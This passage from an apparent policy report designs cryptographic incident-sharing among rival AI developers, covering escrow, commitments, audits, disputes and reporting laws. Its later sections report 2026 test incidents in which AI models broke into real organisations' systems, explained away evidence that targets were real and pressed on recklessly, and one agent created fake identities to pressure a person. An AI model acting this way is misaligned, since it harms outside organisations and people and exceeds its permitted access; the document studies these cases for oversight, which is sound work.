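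Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three. According to the association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, this prevented any two trustees from colluding to read votes or determine the outcome. But one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his private key. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association had to hold the election again.

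heise online's *WTF* observes that these experts had evidently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. For the new election, as Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. The association also introduced written procedures for trustees and replaced Yung, according to DIGIT.

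If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, the old rule fails in about 3% of elections and the new one in about 0.03%. But two trustees can now collude, as a reader commented on Schneier's post. Another reader suggested requiring three of five trustees, which would stop any two from colluding and allow for two lost keys.

The developers can't repeat an emergency the way the association could repeat its election, so they should hold a monthly drill in which all the holders open a dummy record. A drill would reveal a lost share while there was still time to issue new ones.

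### Committing to everything and opening a little

Key holders are unnecessary if the owner is willing to open its own records and the others only need to know that it hasn't altered them. Arms control researchers have designed such a system for states that won't hand over a full list of their nuclear sites. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed it as a way to get states to commit to their warhead numbers early.

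*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies the idea to North Korea. The United States wants a complete declaration of nuclear sites at the start of any deal. North Korea would then be giving a possible attacker a list of targets, which would be especially dangerous if the talks failed.

In the proposed escrow, North Korea writes the full declaration but publishes only one hash. It gets this hash from a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. With four records, it hashes each record, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and hashes those two results to get the top hash. To open record 3, it reveals that record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. Anyone can then recalculate the top hash, and the other three records stay secret.

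Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over the country and give each point a place in the tree. Each place contains a commitment either to a description of a site or to the absence of one. They expect 100 to 200 sites, but an outsider can't tell which commitments describe them. Opening one point takes only 18 additional hashes.

The entry for a site also has layers. The first might give the site's type and location, along with a hash of a second layer that lists warheads and plutonium. North Korea could open the second layer just before an inspection. Each entry includes a random number from the inspectors, to show that the state prepared the entry after receiving the number.

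The grid helps inspectors test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects a hidden site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea opens that point. If the point contains a site, inspectors can visit it later. If it is empty, a special inspection has to follow at once. A state that leaves out a site therefore risks exposure, but only if the other side already has some idea where to look.

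The five developers could use hours instead of map squares. Each week, C would publish one hash covering 168 hourly entries, each containing either an incident or a statement that nothing happened. If E traced an attack that occurred at 2 p.m. on Tuesday to C's model, it could ask C to open the entry for that hour. An entry with no incident would show that C had missed the attack or hidden it.

#### Warhead passports

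*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a successor to the escrow that tracks individual warheads over time, using a "passport" for each one. Whenever a state moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other side a commitment to a new passport entry, which records the time, place, operation and other details. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so the state can't rewrite the history later. The commitments don't reveal which warhead they belong to, or even how many warheads there are.

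With each commitment, the state sends a short zero-knowledge proof that the entry obeys the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time. In tests, producing the proof took about 37 minutes and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. At agreed intervals, the other side can pick a commitment and ask to see certain fields.

Opening one field can reveal others. In one example, Russia asks about an entry and learns that it records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The United States also reveals the link to the previous entry. Maintenance doesn't move a warhead, so Russia can infer that the warhead was at Pantex in the previous entry too. Developers who open part of an incident record should check what that part reveals about the rest.

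The passport also has a procedure for broken rules. If a blizzard delays a train carrying a warhead beyond the permitted time, Russia can't prove compliance, so it marks the entry as an exception and opens the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

Perry and Zhukov combine an American hash function and a Russian one by placing their outputs side by side, so a state would have to defeat both functions to alter an entry. The combination protects secrecy less well, because a flaw in either function could leak the contents. Philippe and colleagues recommend more elaborate combinations that protect against both alteration and leaks as long as one function is sound.

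The system depends on the states' own inventories. Perry and Zhukov argue that governments keep these accurate because an error could mean losing track of a warhead. The passport's developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but no treaty uses it.

In both designs, only the owner can open an entry. This is an advantage for most of an incident record, because a rival that holds only a hash made with a secret random number has no encrypted file to break later. The developers could therefore publish hashes of everything and give key holders access only to the parts that others might urgently need.

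### A break-glass procedure

Break-glass disclosure means opening sealed data in an emergency under rules agreed beforehand, in a way that leaves a record. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can reach but nobody can use unnoticed. For the five developers, the procedure might work like this:

1. **Request.** One named officer at each developer and each government may ask. The signed request states which record and which part of it they need, and what they will do with it.
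2. **Evidence.** The weekly alert is not enough, because it doesn't point to any one developer. The request must include something that links C's incident to present danger, such as an indicator that C and E share, together with logs showing that the attacker is active in E's systems.
3. **Notice.** C has two hours to send the data itself, object, or explain why opening it would make things worse.
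4. **Decision.** The holders check the request against the rules. If at least two in each bloc approve, they release their shares for that part only.
5. **Delivery.** The data goes only to the people named in the request, who may use it only to contain the incident.
6. **Review.** Within a week, both blocs examine what the holders opened and whether it helped.

The record needs separate keys for its parts because they differ so much in value and danger.

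| Part of C's record | Who might need it | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses, file hashes and times | Any developer under attack | Open after two hours' notice |
| How the attacker defeated the safeguard | Developers with a similar weakness | Open only with evidence that the attack is spreading |
| Customer details | Usually nobody outside C's country | Leave to courts and police |
| Model details and full logs | Investigators, after the emergency | Keep with C and publish only a hash |

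If C is offline, the holders can't consult it during the two hours, but they can still open the first part. They should probably not open the second part without C, because instructions for defeating safeguards could, if misused, do more damage than the original incident.

### How exceptions become routine in hospitals

Many hospitals let staff override the normal limits on access to records in an emergency. For example, a doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient who isn't listed as theirs. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, explains that care is too unpredictable for strict rules, and that access to information takes priority over privacy in a crisis.

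In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. Staff used them so often and so widely that they were no longer exceptions. The logs were too large to check for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons came from a ready-made list or explained nothing.

The normal rules didn't match how the staff cared for patients, so most of this use of the override was probably ordinary work rather than snooping. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons showed which needs the normal rules should have covered. Norwegian guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, requires staff who grant themselves access to justify it in writing, and requires hospitals to follow up each case as a departure from the rules.

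The developers would have far fewer openings than a hospital, so people could review every one, but the same drift toward routine use could still occur. If E gets C's attack addresses through the emergency procedure three times in a quarter, the developers should start sharing such addresses routinely through private set intersection. They should also require the requester to describe the danger in its own words, because if a menu listed "urgent security need" first, requesters would soon select it nearly every time.

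### The case against standing keys

Many security experts would object to the whole arrangement because a key that can open records in an emergency could also be stolen, misused or demanded by law when there is no emergency. The intruders who changed the constant in Juniper's firewalls showed how an outsider can take over a secret means of access.

The United States tried to build such access in 1993, when it proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key for use by the police. In 1994, Matt Blaze showed that callers could forge a 16-bit checksum and so encrypt their calls in a way the agencies could not decrypt. The forgery took at most a few tens of thousands of attempts on average. The government later abandoned the plan.

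C could also cheat by sealing gibberish or handing out shares that don't combine correctly, and nobody would notice until the emergency. The monthly drill should therefore sometimes open a real record, which the other bloc picks at random from those old enough to be harmless. C could still falsify the contents, but it would have to invent a plausible record in advance.

The dispute over access to private messages continues in Europe. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which opposes an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. The letter argues that scanning encrypted messages would undermine the protection encryption offers and create opportunities for abuse. It supports measures aimed at suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

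Access to sealed incident records is easier to defend than access to everyone's messages, because the developers choose what to seal and each key opens only one part of one record. They can also limit the danger by destroying the key shares after a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, when most of the addresses in a record will be out of date.

A public log makes misuse harder to hide. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. The holders' software releases a share only after checking that the request is in the log. The log could publish a hash of each request, so that outsiders would learn that a record had been opened but not whose it was. An enclave could apply the same check before releasing a key, but physical attacks have exposed weaknesses in enclaves.

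But the log records only openings that go through the software. If enough holders copy their shares and combine them on another computer, they can read the record without leaving an entry. Logging therefore works against a dishonest minority of holders, while the division of the key between the blocs has to guard against collusion by a group large enough to open the record.

Delays have a similar limit, because only honest holders will wait out the two hours' notice that gives C time to object to a bad request. A time-lock puzzle can build a delay into the encryption itself by requiring a long chain of calculations that nobody can speed up by using more computers. A faster chip would still shorten the wait, and the puzzle would delay honest requests as long as dishonest ones. For attack addresses that lose their value within a day, even two hours may be too long, so C should be able to waive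 the notice with a single signed message.

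## False reports, disputes and responsibility

A developer can follow every rule for sealing and opening records and still seal a false one. Secure computation cannot detect a false report or an omitted incident. Some precautions make false reports and omissions riskier for the developer and leave evidence that people can use when something goes wrong.

### Silence in American threat sharing

Experience with cyber threats suggests that silence will be a more common problem than lying. The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and government bodies have exchanged threat indicators since 2016. The department's inspector general reviewed it in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which includes these figures:

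| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two participants caused most of the swings in volume. A federal agency that had been supplying about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022 over what The Record calls unspecified security concerns. Volume would have recovered only slightly without a cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of that year's public collection.

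The inspectors could see this because the service records who sends what. The weekly alert hides that information. If B entered 0 every week, nobody could tell whether it was free riding (taking warnings without contributing any).

Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues blame free riding largely on the fear of exposing sensitive data, and expect organisations to share more if their data stays encrypted. That seems plausible for companies that know about their incidents and are embarrassed by them, but encryption does not help with companies that make no effort to look for incidents. When the inspectors asked 135 participants for their views on the service, only 10 replied, none of them a federal agency. According to Mondaq, some agencies held back because they feared that wider sharing would endanger continuing operations, and others because they could not easily move classified data into an unclassified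 system.

More participants would not necessarily mean better reports either. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found that membership grew in 2019 and 2020 but the quality of the information improved little.

The service costs about $1 million a month, and in September 2025 CISA had no near-term plans to end it. But its future is uncertain because the 2015 law behind it lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the law protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share threat indicators with the government or each other. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that it expires again on 11 December 2026 and that 35 business groups want Congress to renew it for ten years.

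Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have deterred organisations that had not yet started sharing, and the five developers are in that group. The law would probably not cover the developers fully in any case, because it does not protect sharing with foreign powers, and one of the alert's servers would belong to a rival bloc.

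### Tying the count to a log

The easiest precaution is to make each developer keep a signed log and publish a commitment to it every day. Pedersen commitments, which can be added up, then tie the weekly count to the daily entries. In a toy version, C commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing 2ᵐ × 3ʳ modulo 47.

1. On Monday C has two incidents. It picks the random number 4 and publishes 2² × 3⁴, which is 42.
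2. On Thursday it has three more. It picks 6 and publishes 2³ × 3⁶, which is 4.
3. Anyone can multiply 42 by 4 to get 27. This is a commitment to 5, the sum of the two counts, with the random number 10. (C also commits to 0 on the quiet days, which this example leaves out.)
4. C splits the 5 into shares of 16 and 12, and the 10 into shares of 21 and 12, for the two blocs' servers. These shares add up modulo 23.
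5. The first server publishes 2¹⁶ × 3²¹, which is 2. The second publishes 2¹² × 3¹², which is 37. Their product is 27 again, so C has entered the same count that it committed to during the week.

Nobody learns the count of 5, and no amount of computing power would reveal it from the 27. But a quantum computer could one day let C pretend that it had committed to a different number.

This stops C from revising Monday's figure on Friday in response to rumours of trouble elsewhere, but C can still leave an incident out on Monday. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares commitments to the board game Diplomacy, in which players write down their moves secretly and reveal them together. The players can't change their moves after seeing the others', but they can write nonsense or hand in nothing.

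### Proving that the count follows the rules

Kroll and colleagues also describe how to prove that someone applied a secret rule correctly to secret data. They had government decisions in mind, such as choosing whose taxes to audit. The decision-maker publishes commitments to the rule, the data and the outcome, and then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the rule, applied to the data, produces the outcome. The public can check the proof without seeing any of the three.

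For the alert, the rule would be a public counting program, the data would be C's log, and the outcome would be C's count. C could then not enter 0 if its log contained five incidents. The program could also check that the entries are in chronological order and that each carries a valid signature from the machine that produced it.

The proof shows that the count matches the log, but not that the log is a complete and accurate record of events. It would still be valid if C's analysts never noticed a break-in, or if C kept a second, private log. Warhead inspection has the same gap, called the initialisation problem, because someone has to vouch for the first object.

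### Using a second party's records

An outside witness can partly fill this gap. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built around such witnesses for American surveillance orders, which judges often keep secret for years. In this design, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger. The police or other agency using the order posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. The company handing over the data posts a similar proof.

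The public can then see that every logged request had a judge's approval, without learning who was under surveillance. A forged order would not match any judge's commitment. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to keep a wiretap running. The courts could also use multiparty computation to publish totals, with each judge sending secret shares to servers at the 12 regional appeal courts.

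Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches real events, so their design relies on the parties watching each other. If an agency logs one request and sends the company another, the company can tell the judge, and it has good reason to, because staying silent might make it look like an accomplice. But an agency and a company that collude can post nothing. The design then depends on a judge asking for the paperwork if the data is ever presented as evidence in court.

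In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose a related system that lets the public check secret records against secret rules and prevents officials from back-dating the records.

The five developers' incidents often have a witness too, because the owner of an outside computer system may notice when an AI agent breaks into it. Owners could report break-ins to an agency in their own country, and each developer could compare its log with the agency's list by private set intersection every few months. C would have to explain any incident that was on the agency's list but not in its log. This check works only when the owner notices the break-in and can trace it to C, and incidents inside C's laboratories usually have no outside witness.

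### Random audits and penalties

Auditors can look for missing incidents by comparing C's raw security records with its entries. If they check six randomly chosen weeks a year and C falsified its entries for one week, they have a 12% chance of checking that week. If C falsified five weeks, they have a 47% chance of checking at least one of them.

After C has committed to its log, the two blocs should pick the weeks using a random number they generate jointly, as they would for an algorithm's constants. Neither C nor its auditor should choose the weeks, because whoever controls the draw could rig it. Kroll and colleagues cite an employee of an American lottery association who tampered with the computer that drew the numbers and bought winning tickets.

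The penalty has to be large because auditors would miss most lies. If hiding one bad week is worth $2 million to C, and auditors have a 12% chance of opening that week, C would expect to lose by lying only if the penalty were above about $17 million. If auditors who opened the week would still overlook the missing incident half the time, that threshold doubles to about $35 million.

The auditors must see C's raw records, so the parties again need a person they trust, though on a smaller scale. D and E would doubt an auditor from C's country, and C's government might not admit one from theirs. A workable compromise is that the other bloc picks which weeks to audit, an auditor from C's country retrieves and reads the records, and an observer from the other bloc watches the retrieval but does not read the contents. The observer could at least notice if C handed over records from a different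 machine.

### A disputed alert

Suppose the weekly total reaches 14 and the alert goes out. E takes a product off the market for a week and finds nothing wrong. When the developers discuss it afterwards, A, B, D and E say they entered 3, 0, 2 and 4. C's managers say they had one incident. That makes 10, which should not have set off an alert, so D concludes that the software was wrong.

C can begin by opening its commitment. The numbers in the example are small enough that C could cheat. The commitment 27 also equals 2¹ × 3⁹, so C could open it as a 1 with the random number 9. With the numbers that real systems use, C could not find a second opening and would have to reveal the 5 or refuse.

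If it reveals the 5, everyone learns that C's key sealed a 5 and that C's managers were mistaken about what their company entered. This doesn't prove that the 5 was correct or that the servers handled it properly.

#### Checking the servers

Protocols with identifiable abort typically make every server sign its messages and commit to the secret numbers it uses, so that the others can find out who broke a run. After a failure, each server proves that its messages followed from those numbers, and one that can't has cheated. This helps against a server that sabotages alerts, but not with D's complaint, because the run finished normally. If a message never arrives, the other servers can establish that it is missing, but not whether its sender withheld it or someone cut a cable.

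In some protocols, only the participants can be sure who cheated. E's insurer or a court would need evidence that outsiders can check. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) describes accountability as this kind of evidence, an undeniable cryptographic proof of misbehaviour that gives everyone a reason to follow the protocol.

Asharov and Orlandi introduced proofs of covert cheating that anyone can check in *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012). A later version for garbled circuits works roughly as follows. The garbler makes ten circuits, each from a short random seed, and signs them all. The evaluator gets nine of the ten seeds by oblivious transfer, so the garbler doesn't know which circuits the evaluator will check and can't quit just before getting caught. If a circuit doesn't match its seed, the evaluator publishes the seed and the signature, and anyone can confirm the fraud. A garbler that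 rigs one circuit has a 90% chance of getting caught.

A publicly auditable computation lets outsiders check the answer itself. In the protocol that Baum, Damgård and Orlandi describe in *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2014), the servers keep a commitment to every secret-shared number and publish a record of the run. For the alert, an auditor would multiply the five developers' commitments to get a commitment to the total, follow the remaining steps in the same way, and confirm that "alert" was the right answer. The check works even if every server cheated, but the counts stay secret only if at least one server was honest.

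If this check succeeds, D is wrong about the servers. But "the software was wrong" can mean several things, and the check covers only one.

| Possible error | What the cryptographic evidence can establish | What someone must still examine |
|---|---|---|
| The servers miscalculated | Whether "alert" follows from the committed counts | Nothing further |
| C's software sent 5 instead of 1 | That C's key signed and sealed a 5 | C's program and its internal records |
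| An intruder used C's key | That the signature is valid | C's security records |
| C counted one event five times | That the counting program gives 5 for C's log | The events themselves and the wording of the rule |

#### Reading the log

Someone now has to read C's log for that week. The developers could appoint a small panel in advance, with an engineer from each bloc and a chair acceptable to both blocs. The panel would read the log at C's offices and report only its findings. Kroll and colleagues suggest that courts appoint technical experts, known as special masters, for similar work.

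Suppose the panel finds that one badly configured agent got into the same outside system five times. The counting program counted each entry as a separate incident, while C's managers counted all five as one. The alert was false for E's purposes, even though the servers worked correctly and nobody lied.

The fault lies in the rules, which never stated whether repeated entries count once. A formal proof of the program would not have helped, because it would have checked the program against those same rules.

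### Who explains, who pays and who changes the rules

If the retired judge had sent this alert, the developers would have known whom to question, sue or replace. Without a custodian, they must decide separately who caused the error, who has to explain it, who pays for it and who may change the rules.

Here, everyone who negotiated the rules helped cause the error, but C has to explain it because only C has the log. The rules should set a deadline for the explanation, since C has little reason to hurry.

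E would like C to pay for the lost week of sales, but this would make later alerts less reliable, because a developer that had to pay for every false alarm would not report incidents it was unsure about. It would be better for each developer to bear the cost of its own response to an honest alert, much as the 2015 American law shields companies that share threat data. Penalties would then apply to deliberate lies, altered messages and refusals to cooperate.

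The developers could deposit money with a bank and forfeit it if someone produces a publicly checkable proof of cheating. No court would have to act, which is attractive when the parties live under rival governments. But such proofs exist only for breaches of the protocol. A server operator that sends a forged message could lose its deposit automatically, but people would have to investigate before a developer could lose its deposit for leaving out an incident.

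The developers could handle refusals with a rule borrowed from American courts, which may presume that evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately destroyed it. If C refused to open its commitment or its log, the others could treat its report as false. But C's government might forbid it to open them. C would then be penalised for obeying the law, so the agreement between the governments should hold a government responsible for any refusal it orders.

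Someone must also decide whether five entries by one agent count as one. A programmer could decide this by changing a line of code, and nobody outside the team might notice. Kroll and colleagues warn lawmakers against leaving such gaps in the rules to programmers, who usually have no expertise in the policy and don't answer to the public for it. A program also applies one interpretation to every case until somebody changes it.

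Both governments and all five developers should therefore approve changes to the counting rule, and a new rule should apply only to future weeks. Otherwise, a bloc that disliked an alert could cancel it by changing the rule. Kroll and colleagues also suggest expiry dates for rules in software, so that people have to reconsider them. An expired counting rule should stay in force until the parties agree on a new one, because if it lapsed, as the American sharing law did, both blocs would be left without warnings.

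### What reporting laws require

Some developers must already report serious incidents to an authority, whatever they share with each other.

| Rule | Who must answer | To whom | Deadline for incidents | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
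| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
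| US accord of September 2026 | Six American companies | Their boards and auditors | None reported | None, since it is voluntary |

An encrypted report would satisfy the three laws only if the authority could decrypt and read it. California, for example, requires a short, plain description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. A secret share, a commitment or a one-word alert contains neither. C could attach a zero-knowledge proof as extra evidence, but officials still need an account of what happened.

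The laws also cover fewer incidents than the weekly count does. Under the Californian law, an incident generally has to involve death or injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An agent that gets into an outside system but does no damage would usually not qualify. C could leave all five of its incidents out of the alert without breaking that law, so the agreement among the developers would need its own penalties.

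The penalties in the two American states look small compared with the $17 million in the audit example. The European fine could be far larger for a big company. The European law also applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever that company is based, so it is the only one of these rules that could easily cover developers in both blocs.

Under the American accord, by contrast, the six companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. For now, companies mostly supervise themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,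 Safety Promises*.

The reported terms include no duty to tell the government or anyone else about an incident, so there is no required submission to encrypt. The accord could still help the alert. Open Magazine reports that its commitments include independent audits as well as internal ones. Auditors with access to a company's raw records could also check its weekly counts, if their contracts allowed it. A rival bloc would want to know who pays the auditors and who can dismiss them.

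### Bribes, summonses and testimony

A human custodian is a single target. Someone can bribe or threaten the judge, and a court can order the judge to hand over every report. With one server in each bloc, a court that seizes the files in its own country gets only random-looking shares. This protects C from a hostile government, but it also obstructs a court with a good reason to look, such as one hearing E's claim that C hid an attack.

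Nobody can question a server about why it counted five entries as five incidents. The developers can replace its software, but that gives E no explanation or compensation. It also won't make the next person who writes the rules more careful, as a colleague's dismissal might.

Each bloc should therefore name an officer who is responsible for its server. The officer would keep the signed records, attend hearings, explain failures and lose the post for serious negligence. Someone could bribe or threaten this officer too, but an officer acting alone could not read the counts, and the other server would detect any change the officer made to the answer.

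## Triage and judgment in an AI emergency

Someone has to decide what an alert means before anyone is held accountable for it. The weekly computation applies a rule people wrote earlier to figures people entered, and the rule may not suit the event.

Suppose D discovers that two of its AI agents have been leaving each other instructions on a public website. Someone at D has to decide whether this fits the agreed category, which is an agent getting into an outside system without permission. Anyone may post on this website, so on a strict reading it doesn't fit, and D enters 0. Someone also has to judge how serious it is, which depends on what the instructions were for. If D reports it anyway, the other developers have to consider whether D is mistaken, or is exaggerating a harmless fault to get them to stop using similar agents. They then have to decide whom to alert and what to tell those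 people to do.

A computed match can help with each of these decisions, but it makes none of them.

### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose the developers run the alert every day. The rule goes off on 95% of days with a real emergency and on only 1% of ordinary days, and one day in 1,000 brings an emergency. Over 100,000 days, the results would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
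| Emergency | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary day | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 1 in 12. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of an emergency once an alert has gone off:

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The developers would get about four alerts a year and a real one roughly every three years. By the time a real one came, some of the people on call might well have stopped responding quickly.

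Making the rule more sensitive hardly raises the share of alerts that are real. Even if it caught every emergency, that share would be about 1 in 11. Cutting false alarms from 1% of ordinary days to 0.1% would raise it to about half, but the obvious way to do that, raising the threshold, would also miss more emergencies. The share depends just as heavily on how common emergencies are, which nobody knows. If emergencies occurred on 1 day in 100, about half the alerts would be real even under the original rule.

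A person who looks into each alert can improve these odds. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the real emergencies and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, about 86 real and 50 false alerts remain, so 63% are real. However, the reviewer has also dismissed nine or ten real emergencies, in addition to the five that the rule missed. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore be able to keep a case open.

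The calculation also holds only if the reviewer looks at new evidence. A reviewer who only re-adds the same five counts will confirm nearly every alert.

### The test break-ins of 2026

Real incidents show how much of this work a protocol could have done. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a tester asks an AI model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had entered real organisations' systems during such exercises.

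On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search this prompted. Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by Friday. On Monday it notified the organisations affected and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was involved. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

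Meta disclosed a similar case on 6 August and attributed it to a misconfigured test by Irregular (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

If each developer had listed the outside firms involved in its incidents, a private set intersection of these lists in the last week of July might have connected Google's case with Anthropic's almost two months before Google's became public. This assumes Google would have entered its case, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company kept quiet about it for months.

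No match was possible before late July because Anthropic had not yet discovered its own incidents, although the oldest dated from January. OpenAI's announcement helped because it described what had happened. The single word "alert" would have given Anthropic a reason to search its records, but not to look for tests that had reached the internet.

| Question | How to answer it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
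| Did several developers use the same testing firm? | Match | The firm's name |
| Did one malicious file turn up in several places? | Match | The file's hash |
| Did different models reach the same outside system? | Match | Internet addresses |
| Did the incidents happen at the same time? | Match | Start and end times |
| Did the model believe its target was simulated? | Read the record | Its written reasoning, and replays of the run |
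| Did it think it had permission? | Read the record | The task's instructions and its reasoning |
| Did it hide anything? | Read the record | Everything it did and wrote |
| Would it have stopped by itself? | Read the record | Replays from the same point |

#### What the models believed

Questions that could be answered only by reading took weeks to resolve, and some of the answers changed. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misconfiguration. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models, which seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stated that an in-depth analysis was still under way.

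Anthropic withdrew the earlier judgment in its full assessment in September. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

The investigators tested those statements in several ways. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the case that worried them most, had repeatedly written that the internet it had reached was simulated. In one test, the investigators showed each piece of evidence from the run, by itself, to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly written this about only 1% of it.

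The investigators also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned more often that they might be real, but carried on about as often as before. It reliably abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

Another revision concerned an unreleased research model that had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. When the investigators later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

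The ranking of the cases changed too. In July, Anthropic said the most serious impact came from a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 had reached several hundred rows of a company's data. By September it was most concerned about Mythos 5 because of how that model had behaved. Both rankings are reasonable, but a developer needs the ranking by damage to warn affected customers and the ranking by behaviour to decide whether to keep using a model.

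Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. But in a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" during its own tests, according to The Record. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in those tests, and Ortutay reports that one agent created fake online identities to pressure a person. A list of addresses or file hashes would not have revealed this difference between the cases.

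#### How many incidents were there?

Deciding what to count required judgment. UK AISI declared one security incident but found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 alone as nine of 43 runs. With a threshold of 12, the 19 actions alone would trigger the weekly alert, but a rule that counted runs would need two more, and one that counted incidents would need 11 more.

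Finding the incidents also took a lot of sorting. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 runs and missed a group of records that contained a fourth incident. Staff found that group in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that was to review the case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A simple first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 1.3 million flagged records.

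Besides reaching its own verdict, Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to the records and to employees who could share confidential information. METR is in effect a human custodian for this case. Rival developers would probably want a similar arrangement before accepting a company's account of its own model.

### A language model as custodian

A capable language model might also be able to do this reading. Inside an enclave, it could read full reports from all five developers, assess them, release a short verdict and erase everything. In the disputed alert, it might have found within a minute that a single badly configured agent had caused all five of C's incidents, without showing C's log to anyone.

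Schneier's *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* discusses a proposal to use an AI model as a trusted third party, called Trusted Capable Model Environments. The system would restrict the model's inputs and outputs, control which information can flow where, and keep no memory between runs. The aim is to answer questions that are too complicated for cryptography, such as which of two business plans is the riskier investment. Both sides could test the model beforehand as often as they liked, which they could not do with a human custodian. They could also delete it afterwards.

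In March 2025, Schneier called the idea "mostly science fiction" but fascinating. A reader replied that an ordinary program could handle the simple cases, such as comparing two incomes. Another asked how anyone would know the model had really been deleted. An enclave's attestation partly answers that question, as long as nobody has tampered with the hardware.

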